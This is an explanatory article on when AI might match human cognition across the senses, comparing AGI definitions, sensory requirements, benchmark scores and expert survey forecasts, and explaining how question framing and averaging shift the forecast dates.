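# When machines will match human cognition across the senses: the forecasts and the reasons behind them

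## The question and the terms it needs

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that turns data from cameras, microphones and other sensors into usable information about the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of when it will arrive span decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they mean different things by "human level".

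Discussions of the subject often treat two questions as one. The sensory question is when machines will process the same kinds of sensory data as people: light, sound, pressure on the skin, the position of the limbs, smells and tastes. The performance question is when machines will do as well as people in general, including at reasoning, learning and practical work as well as seeing and hearing. A machine could succeed on one and fail on the other. For example, software can name every object in a photograph without being able to choose what to do about them, and a text-only chatbot can work through a legal problem without processing images.

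Researchers disagree about how much general performance depends on the senses. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each extra one probably helps. In *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*, Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025) start from embodied cognition, the view that human thinking is tied to how the body interacts with its surroundings. If that is right, a machine without a body will lack some aspects of intelligence, but they call this an untested conjecture.

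### Coffee in a strange kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in an interview that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post about a workshop on milestones for general AI, turned the remark into a test. The robot starts at the front door, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Most ten-year-olds can do this with a little practice.

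The task needs four kinds of ability:

- Sensing collects the data. A camera records pixels, a microphone records changes in air pressure, and sensors in the arm record its joint angles and the load on its wrist.
- Perception finds the kettle among the pixels, and picks the words "the coffee's in that cabinet" out of the sound, along with the pointing hand that shows which cabinet.
- Reasoning covers the order of the steps, where people tend to keep mugs, and what to do if there is no kettle.
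- Movement carries the plan out, and in doing so changes what the sensors record next.

These abilities overlap in time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a grasp in which vision estimates where contact should happen, the joint sensors give the arm's position, and force or touch confirms that contact took place.

Mon-Williams and colleagues built a robot arm that did the kitchen part of the job, using a design with clearly separate components. A user said they were tired, had friends coming for cake and would like a hot drink. Speech software turned this into text. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, broke the request into steps such as finding a mug, scooping coffee and pouring water, and wrote code for each step by adapting examples from a library. A different program located the mug using images from a depth camera, which records distance as well as colour. When the arm put the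 mug down, a peak in upward force showed that it had reached the table. Force readings also measured how much water had been poured when the camera could not see the cup.

The vision program sometimes confused objects of similar shape, and it lost track of the cup more often as the arm blocked more of the view. The task was also much easier than Wozniak's, because the researchers had written the example motions for pouring, scooping and opening doors beforehand, and the arm didn't have to enter a house or find the kitchen.

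An informal experiment shows that a machine can fail at making coffee for reasons unrelated to physical movement. In *can claude teach me to make coffee*, the blogger philh did the physical work and took still photographs with a phone, while Anthropic's chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave directions based on them. Some errors were in perception, as when the chatbot mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee when a jar of real instant coffee stood beside it. Another failure looks more like reasoning, because once a saucepan turned up, the chatbot stopped looking for a kettle and never asked for a picture of the counter where the kettle was. Limited sensing also contributed, since a few still photographs leave out most of what a person picks up by glancing around. This is one anecdote, and readers who repeated it with other models reported results ranging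 from nearly faultless guidance to hopeless confusion.

### The senses and their machine counterparts

Physiologists also separate collecting data from interpreting it. *13.1 Sensory Receptors*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter, defines sensation as the activation of receptor cells by a stimulus, and perception as the central processing of those signals into a meaningful pattern. People do not perceive everything they sense. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for humanoid robots. It limits sensing to the hardware and the basic signal processing that digitises the surroundings, and places the detection and understanding of objects in a separate cognitive layer.

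A sensory modality is one kind of sensory input, such as sight or hearing. The familiar list of five leaves out balance, temperature, pain and proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving. The total depends on how finely one divides the senses. Touch alone splits into pressure, vibration, stretch and hair movement, and some lists reach 17.

| Human sense | Where the body detects it | Nearest machine sensor |
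|---|---|---|
| Sight | Light-sensitive cells in the retina | Camera, often with depth measurement |
| Hearing | Cells in the inner ear that respond to vibration | Microphone, or an array of them to locate a sound |
| Touch | Pressure, vibration and stretch receptors in the skin | Tactile pads and films, force sensors |
| Body sense | Receptors in muscles, tendons and joints | Joint encoders (which measure angles), torque sensors |
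| Balance | Inner ear | Inertial measurement unit (acceleration and rotation) |
| Temperature | Heat and cold receptors | Thermal sensor |
| Pain | Receptors for damage or extreme stimuli | No direct counterpart; software can infer likely damage from force, touch and heat readings |
| Smell | Chemical receptors in the nose | Gas-sensor array ("electronic nose") |
| Taste | Chemical receptors on the tongue | Liquid-sensor array ("electronic tongue") |

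Some of these pairs are close matches. The survey *Recent Advancements in Humanoid Robot Heads* likens the inertial units in certain robots to the human inner ear. Machines can also carry sensors with no human equivalent, such as infrared cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Other pairs perform less alike than their names suggest. One common type of touch sensor films a soft gel pad from behind as it deforms. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, these sensors pick up finer spatial detail than human skin but record only 30 to 60 frames a second. Receptors deep in human skin respond to vibrations of around 250 cycles a second. A camera would need to record more than 500 frames a second to follow those vibrations, and software can't recover what a slower camera misses.

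The opposite case is good sensors with weak processing, and telling the two apart takes some work. A robot that drops a cup may have had too little data from its fingertips, or it may have had enough and used it poorly.

Senses can also partly substitute for one another. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a literature survey, cites an experiment in which researchers numbed people's touch receptors. The participants became much less dexterous but could eventually finish the task using only vision and body sense. So a robot with poor touch may still make the coffee, but more slowly and with more spills. According to the survey, robots have well-developed body sense, but their touch is worse than people's.

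### Models, benchmarks and baselines

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Google's PaLM-E was an early example for robots. According to *LLMs augmented hierarchical reinforcement learning with action primitives for long-horizon manipulation tasks*, its developers joined a language model to a vision model and trained the combined model to turn text, images and readings of the robot's own state into movement commands written as text. The coffee-making arm instead used a language model as one program in a chain. This arrangement is still common. The review *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* finds that language models in robotics mostly interpret instructions and plan tasks, and do not typically replace low-level perception, motion planning or feedback control. A better language model may therefore improve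 a robot's plans without improving its grip.

Text needs separate treatment because people read by sight, or by touch with braille, while a language model receives text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters converted into numbers. The model doesn't have to make out letters on a page, so its skill with typed text is not evidence that it can see. Burnell and colleagues call receiving text this way, in one sense, an easier version of reading, and they propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it in print.

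Researchers compare machines with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 80% means little until people have taken the same test. The human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on that test. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to be tested under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and they want the test items kept private so that no system has trained on the answers. They suggest testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system's result is then its position within that group, so a system above the median does better than at least half of the people tested.

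The choice of group matters a great deal. Hardly any adults know how to read a chest X-ray, so a program could outperform a random sample of them and still do poorly compared with radiologists.

### Three kinds of system

Three cases help separate the sensory question from the performance question. A text-only system receives and produces text. An audiovisual system also sees and hears, either live or from recordings. An embodied system also touches things and moves in the physical world.

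In the unfamiliar kitchen, a text-only system can explain how to make coffee and answer typed questions, but someone has to describe the kitchen to it. An audiovisual system can look for the kettle itself and listen to the householder, but a person still has to do the physical work. Only an embodied system can do that work itself, as Wozniak's test requires.

*Neural Brain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI for robots, treats the lack of a body as a fundamental limit of language models. This limit hardly matters for some jobs, such as accounting, where the work arrives largely as documents, but it matters more for plumbing. The three labels describe which data and actions a system has, not how well it uses them. A clumsy robot that plans poorly is still embodied, and a text-only system may reason far better. Taste and smell fit none of the three neatly, since a robot can touch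 and move without either.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will exist. Careful forecasters rarely name one year. They give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of their belief across the possible dates, including "never". Suppose that someone gives these figures, invented for illustration, for a robot that can make coffee in any home:

| Years from now | Chance that the robot exists by then |
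|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 35 | 50% |
| 60 | 65% |
| 100 | 80% |

The remaining 20% is the chance that the robots take more than a century to arrive or never do. The median year is the one by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, here 35 years away. The 10% year is five years away. A journalist could accurately report this same forecast as a one-in-ten chance of such robots within five years or as a median of 35 years. Which figure matters depends on the use. A government that needs ten years to prepare should care more about the 20% in the second row than about the median.

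The median is also not the most likely year. In this table, the cumulative probability rises by two percentage points a year over the first decade, but by only one point a year just before the median. The median is not an average either. An average date does not exist when "never" has some probability, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

A conditional forecast assumes that something else is true. Suppose the same person forecasts when the robot will arrive, assuming it arrives within 100 years. They gave that an 80% chance, so the new median is the year by which their original probability reaches 40%, or about year 25 if the chance is spread evenly between the rows. The median is now ten years earlier, although the forecaster has not changed their mind. Other conditions concern the world, such as "provided that no war or law halts research". Such a forecast does not include the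 likelihood of the condition, so its date is not comparable with an unconditional one.

The passage of time is also a condition. If ten years go by and no such robot exists, the first 20 points of probability drop out, and the median of what is left falls about 52 years from the original starting date. That is some 17 years later than the original median, even though nothing else in the forecast has changed. A forecaster whose median keeps moving later may be making excuses, or may have held a wide distribution from the start.

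Surveys also require combining many people's forecasts into one. An analyst can take the median of the respondents' median years, or average their probabilities for each year and find when the average reaches 50%. The two methods can give different dates from the same answers, and either can hide a split between respondents who expect the event soon and those who doubt it will ever happen.

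## What counts as human level, and which senses it includes

The same AI system can count as AGI under one definition and fall short under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on a profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence of AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure its size.

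Definitions of human level differ in which people the machine has to match, at which tasks, and at what cost. They rarely list the senses a machine needs, so the reader has to infer them from the tasks.

### Definitions based on work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a series of surveys of AI researchers run by AI Impacts, a research group. The round had 2,778 respondents. The paper defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

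The word "every" covers all the senses, although the definition mentions none, because electricians work partly by feel, perfumers by smell and tea tasters by taste. HLMI doesn't require any one machine to do everything. A large collection of specialised machines could qualify, and one of them might only smell perfume.

The same survey asked about full automation of labour, the point at which unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents placed this more than sixty years later than HLMI, although the two sound like almost the same event. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One explanation they suggest is that people think of physical manipulation when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

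The order of the questions makes this plausible. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and the first three of those jobs involve physical work. But when asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare, management, and the arts and media. Construction and repair trades did not reach the top five. If doubts about robot hands explained most of the gap, electricians and plumbers should have come up more often, though healthcare does include surgeons. The questions also differed in that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

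*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the same abbreviation for an easier standard. For one of its two groups of respondents, HLMI meant *human*-level machine intelligence, which arrives when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks came from O*NET, a United States database of occupations that includes manual jobs, so touch and movement count. But machines could fail at every task that depends on smell or taste and still meet the definition.

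The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes physical work. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how professionals performed in 2025. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people. A footnote to the same post summarises AGI differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard, though "vast majority" may allow more exceptions.

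Non-physical work involves more than text. Film editors, interpreters and graphic designers work mostly at desks, but a system that cannot see or hear could hardly outperform nine-tenths of them. So this version of AGI needs to see and hear at a professional level. It does not need touch, so it could exist even if robots could not do simple physical tasks such as making a bed.

### Definitions based on a list of tests

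Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit forecasts, hosts two well-known questions on general AI. Anthony (2020) posed the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. To meet its criteria, a single unified software system must pass a set of tests that a typical university-educated person could easily complete (Metaculus, 2023). One is a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which the machine must pass for a person in a text conversation. Two others require sight, but none requires hearing or touch. The system must take the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages, and must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen.

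The harder question is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires only that at least some humans can complete each test, so the tests can be much more difficult. The Turing test lasts two hours, the judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. Because sound arrives as files, the system does not have to follow several people talking in a noisy room.

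*When will the first general AI system be devised* also has a robotics clause. Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a scale model car. Few well-known forecasting questions require a body, but this test is fairly lenient. One success is enough, so a robot that failed with nine kits and completed the tenth would pass. The clause also doesn't mention touch. People with numbed fingers can still finish manual tasks, though slowly, and a robot that assembled the car using only cameras and readings from its joints would pass.

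### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which places general intelligence on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. They rate systems on performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They think the usual meaning of AGI is closest to Competent AGI, which performs at the Competent level on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and similar models at Emerging.

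The phrase "skilled adults" makes the scale's standard harder to meet than it first appears. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, a program that writes down tunes by ear would have to match trained musicians rather than adults in general.

One of their six principles limits the framework to cognitive tasks. Physical ability increases a system's generality, but AGI doesn't require it. They note that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that robots seem to be lagging behind other AI. That lag is a poor reason to leave physical work out of a definition, because it affects when machines will meet a standard, not whether the standard is sensible. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind AGI, objects more broadly that ranking mental tasks above physical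 ones is a value judgement, and that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests. Examples include Wozniak's coffee test and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's proposal that an AGI should be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

Some definitions don't make clear whether physical work counts. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which could easily include building and nursing. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

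Robotics researchers have their own definitions. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines embodied AGI as a system that interacts in a human-like way and performs diverse, open-ended real-world tasks at human-level proficiency. Its roadmap has five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars, and requires a complete set of senses from the third level. In May 2025 it placed existing systems between the first and second levels. *Physical AI* requires a physical AGI to work across different tasks, places and robot bodies, and to learn what it lacks without engineers redesigning it for each job. It says that more sensors, a larger model or a longer list of tasks would not by themselves establish generality.

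### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". To make this testable, the paper uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of studying which test scores rise and fall together. AI systems are tested on these abilities with tasks adapted from those that psychologists give people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

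| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for vision and hearing include producing images and speech as well as perceiving them. GPT-5 earned two vision points for generating pictures and video, and two of a possible four for interpreting images and clips. It earned none for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube, or for scanning a complex scene, such as finding the way through a maze. In hearing, it earned all four points for transcribing speech and two of three for its own voice, but none for telling similar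 speech sounds apart, for rhythm or for musical judgement. Without the points for making images and speech, GPT-5 scored two out of seven for vision and four out of seven for hearing.

Sight and hearing also count toward the score in rows other than their own. Eight of the ten points for working memory involve remembering sounds, images or combinations of the two. A text-only system could therefore score at most a little over 70.

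Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and motor skill because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. But interpreting touch is mental work too. Working out from fingertip readings that a cup is slipping is the same sort of problem as working out from pixels that it is falling. A bad touch sensor could spoil the test, but so could a bad camera, and they still included vision. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people. Replacement AI is close to HLMI, so someone could consistently expect AGI as they define it soon and HLMI much later.

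The total is also less exact than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to grade by hand, and they expect graders' estimates to differ. The examples are in English, and equal weighting is one of many reasonable choices. The 57% score applies only to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and not to its successors.

### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise weak spots:

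M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for each ability, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores), and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down even further. A system with two abilities, scoring 90 and 10, gets 50 on the ordinary average, 30 on the geometric mean and 18 on the harmonic mean.

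Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the figure in the table. Most of the drop from 58% to 24% comes from GPT-5's zero for storing memories. If that score rose to 30%, the ordinary average would go up by only three points, but Fourati's measure would go up a lot.

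The warning about averages is sound, but the 24% figure isn't very reliable. A single zero makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on how tiny that number is. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles on which the Pro version scored about 18%. But the two scales are unrelated, so the closeness could be a coincidence.

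The method has a bigger problem with the senses, because it treats every ability on the list as essential. If a blind adult scored 100 on nine abilities and zero on vision, their ordinary average would be 90, but their harmonic mean would be almost zero, which is absurd as a measure of their intelligence. A harmonic mean makes sense for memory, because so many other abilities depend on it. Using one for sight wrongly assumes that people need vision to be generally intelligent.

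### Profiles instead of totals

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, a different set from the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues use. The framework gives no total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

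Ranking a system against the human sample on each of the ten faculties gives a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They don't set any of these profiles as the threshold for AGI.

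The framework describes sight, hearing and text in detail. The visual abilities range from detecting brightness to understanding events in a video, and the auditory ones from judging loudness to recognising a speaker and following what they mean. It covers touch, smell and temperature in one short passage. Burnell and colleagues expect these senses to be useful for cooking or manufacturing, but leave out the details because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. However, the framework includes motor control of a body or robot, which it classes under generation. Testers who followed it closely would examine how well a system moves a robot hand, but would have no matching list of abilities for what the hand feels.

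Since perception counts as one faculty, testers would also have to combine sight, hearing and text into one score. A simple average would let excellent vision make up for deafness, which is Fourati's complaint on a smaller scale. Many of the tests still have to be built. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Perception already had some useful benchmarks.

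### Hard cases

Some of these definitions set standards that blind or deaf adults, or even all adults, would not meet. On the Hendrycks score, a blind adult would lose the ten points for vision and most of those for visual memory, and a deaf adult could lose a similar number for sound. Even with perfect marks elsewhere, either might score in the 80s rather than 100. Burnell and colleagues' profile would instead show the low result in perception beside nine ordinary ones. No individual meets the standard for HLMI or the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, because nobody is better than other workers at every job, so both definitions describe something closer to a whole workforce than a person.

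Most of these definitions give little weight to smell, though losing it affects daily life. A person who cannot smell would lose no points on the Hendrycks score and would not fall short on any ability that Burnell and colleagues describe in detail. A machine would need smell only to meet the definitions of HLMI or full automation of labour, because "every task" includes a perfumer's work.

The next case is a delivery robot that finds its way with lidar, a sense people lack, and has no ordinary camera. Morris and colleagues judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so getting around a building by lidar would be as good as getting around by sight. But lidar does not record the colours in a photograph, so the robot would fail the image tasks on the Hendrycks list. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as lidar, but leave them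 to future versions of the framework. A definition based on practical results can cover unfamiliar senses that would usually be left out of one based on a list of human abilities.

A program that writes excellent legal briefs and software but can't tie a shoelace could count as AGI under the definitions used by the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris and colleagues, or Hendrycks and colleagues. It would not meet the standard for the harder Metaculus question, HLMI or full automation of labour. Supporters of the first three definitions can fairly reply that a paralysed lawyer can't tie a shoelace either, and nobody considers the lawyer less intelligent for it. The comparison works if the program understands laces well enough to talk a child through the knot. If it doesn't, it lacks knowledge of the physical world, which its lack of hands doesn't explain.

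### Does general intelligence need the senses?

Some researchers think a body is essential. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) argues that approaches centred on the brain or on computation are of limited use in complex real situations because they overlook how intelligence interacts with a body and its surroundings. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) goes further and calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence. On this view, a system that can sense, explore and act will have its own goals and adapt as the world changes, while conventional approaches produce rigid models. This argument wrongly treats agency as a necessary result of having a body, since a factory robot can have a body, sensors and motors and still only repeat the same weld.

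The main evidence on the other side is that text-only language models already perform remarkably well on a range of tasks, as Burnell and colleagues observe. There is also the human example of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and went on to earn a university degree and write books.

Neither Helen Keller's life nor the example of language models shows that a mind can develop without any senses. Keller learned language through touch, so her life shows only that a person can do without both sight and hearing. Language models learn from text written by people who could see, hear and feel, so they draw on human senses indirectly.

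Much of the disagreement is about whether a system needs a sense to learn about the world or only to act in it. Someone who goes blind at forty, for example, still knows what a staircase looks like. Morris and colleagues don't include physical skill in their definition, but they leave open the possibility that a system needs a body to acquire the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks. Researchers could test this by training similar models with and without images, sound or robot data, then asking them questions purely in words, such as which of two stacks of boxes will topple. If the models with the extra data did much better even on these questions, the case for embodiment would be much stronger.

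Which senses a machine needs also depends on the definition of human level. No single sense seems necessary for general intelligence, meaning the ability to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems, though it is still an open question whether a system could manage with none. But to replace human labour, machines need every sense that anyone uses at work.

The table below shows which definitions each of the three kinds of system could meet if it were as capable as its inputs and actions allow.

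| Definition | Senses and actions needed | Text-only | Audiovisual | Embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Everything used in any job | No | No | Yes, if it can also smell and taste |
| HLMI, 90% version (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Sight, hearing, touch and movement | No | No, because too many jobs are manual | Yes, probably without smell or taste |
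| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Sight and hearing for desk work | No | Yes | Yes, but the body is unnecessary |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Text and images | No | Yes | Yes |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Text, images, audio files and robot assembly | No | No | Yes |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Whatever most cognitive tasks need | Possibly | Yes | Yes, and physical skill adds generality |
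| Score of 100 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Sight and hearing | No, little more than 70 | Yes | Yes, with no extra points for touch |
| Above the median in all ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Sight, hearing and text in detail; motor control listed | Unlikely | Depends on how testers weigh motor control | Yes |
| Embodied AGI (*Toward Embodied AGI*) | All senses needed for open-ended physical tasks | No | No | Yes |

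## What the forecasts say and how wording moves them

The latest forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098. Definitions explain part of the spread, since a system that only does desk work needs far fewer abilities than machines that could take over every job. But groups that answer nearly the same question can still differ by decades, and rewording the question can move the median within one survey by more than half a century.

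### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. The questions have stayed almost the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the rounds. For the newest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers responded in December 2024, so they had not seen GPT-5 or any other system released in 2025 or 2026. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

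AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways and gives each respondent only one of them. Some respondents receive fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. Others receive fixed dates and estimate how likely HLMI is within 10 years, within 20 years, and by a more distant date. Grace and colleagues get later forecasts from the respondents who receive fixed dates, even though someone with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way.

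In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. It isn't clear which form of question better captures what people believe. Asking for the year of a 50% chance assumes the chance will get that high, which may encourage early answers. People asked for the chance "within 20 years" may feel safer giving a low number.

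Each respondent supplies only three points, so AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them. It uses the gamma distribution, in which the probability that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = 1/(Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

k sets the shape of the curve, including how slowly the probability builds up at first, and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. The constant Γ(k) makes the total probability 100%. Software picks the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the person's three answers. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year this average reaches 50%.

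Averaging in this way pulls the combined forecast strongly toward the early dates. For example, suppose two invented respondents both have the simplest gamma curve (k = 1), one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100. The midpoint of their medians is 55 years, but the average of their curves reaches 50% after only 26 years, when the first curve is at about 83.5% and the second is at about 16.5%.

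Another drawback of the gamma curve is that it always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that the event may never happen. Three answers per person also do little to constrain the curve's far end. The answers constrain a median thirty years away reasonably well, but a median ninety years away depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

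The table gives the years by which the average respondent's probability reached 50% in the last three rounds.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round, and 2061 for the first round in 2016. So the date hardly moved for six years, then came 13 years closer in the fourteen months before October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that interval. The size of the drop is a little uncertain because the respondents changed too. AI Impacts noted when it announced the results that it had gone from two venues to six.

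The gap between the last two dates in each row is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. The survey's researchers suggest that people picture physical work only when they think about jobs, which may be part of the explanation. Sarma and colleagues suggest instead that full automation requires machines to be in use as well as capable. This misreads the survey, whose instructions were to judge feasibility and not adoption. (RAND's researchers disclose that language models did most of the drafting, with people checking and revising.) But respondents may have misread it in the same way, because it's hard to think about when the last surgeon's job could be automated without also thinking about licences, lawsuits and nervous patients.

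The early part of the two curves suggests that people disagree less than the medians imply. In the 2023 round, the average probability reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation, ten years apart. It then took another 20 years to reach 50% for HLMI and another 79 for full automation. The HLMI curve therefore rises about two percentage points a year between 10% and 50%, and the full-automation curve only about half a point, so the same shift in probability moves the full-automation date roughly four times as far. This could also be why that date came 48 years closer between 2022 and 2023 while the HLMI date came only 13 years closer.

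None of this shows which question gets the better answer. A news story that gives either 2042 or 2098 as the year AI researchers expect machines to outperform people reports only one of two inconsistent answers.

### A standing panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes them as computer scientists, economists and technologists, a wider group than people who write technical papers. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

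Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

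These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree in time. Including it gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it treats the medians of several separate answers as if one person had given them all, but its result is fairer to compare with the 2042 figure for HLMI.

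The event also depends partly on people's judgment. A system could meet every criterion and still take years to persuade half of a panel of experts, or panel members could accept a system that fails in several occupations.

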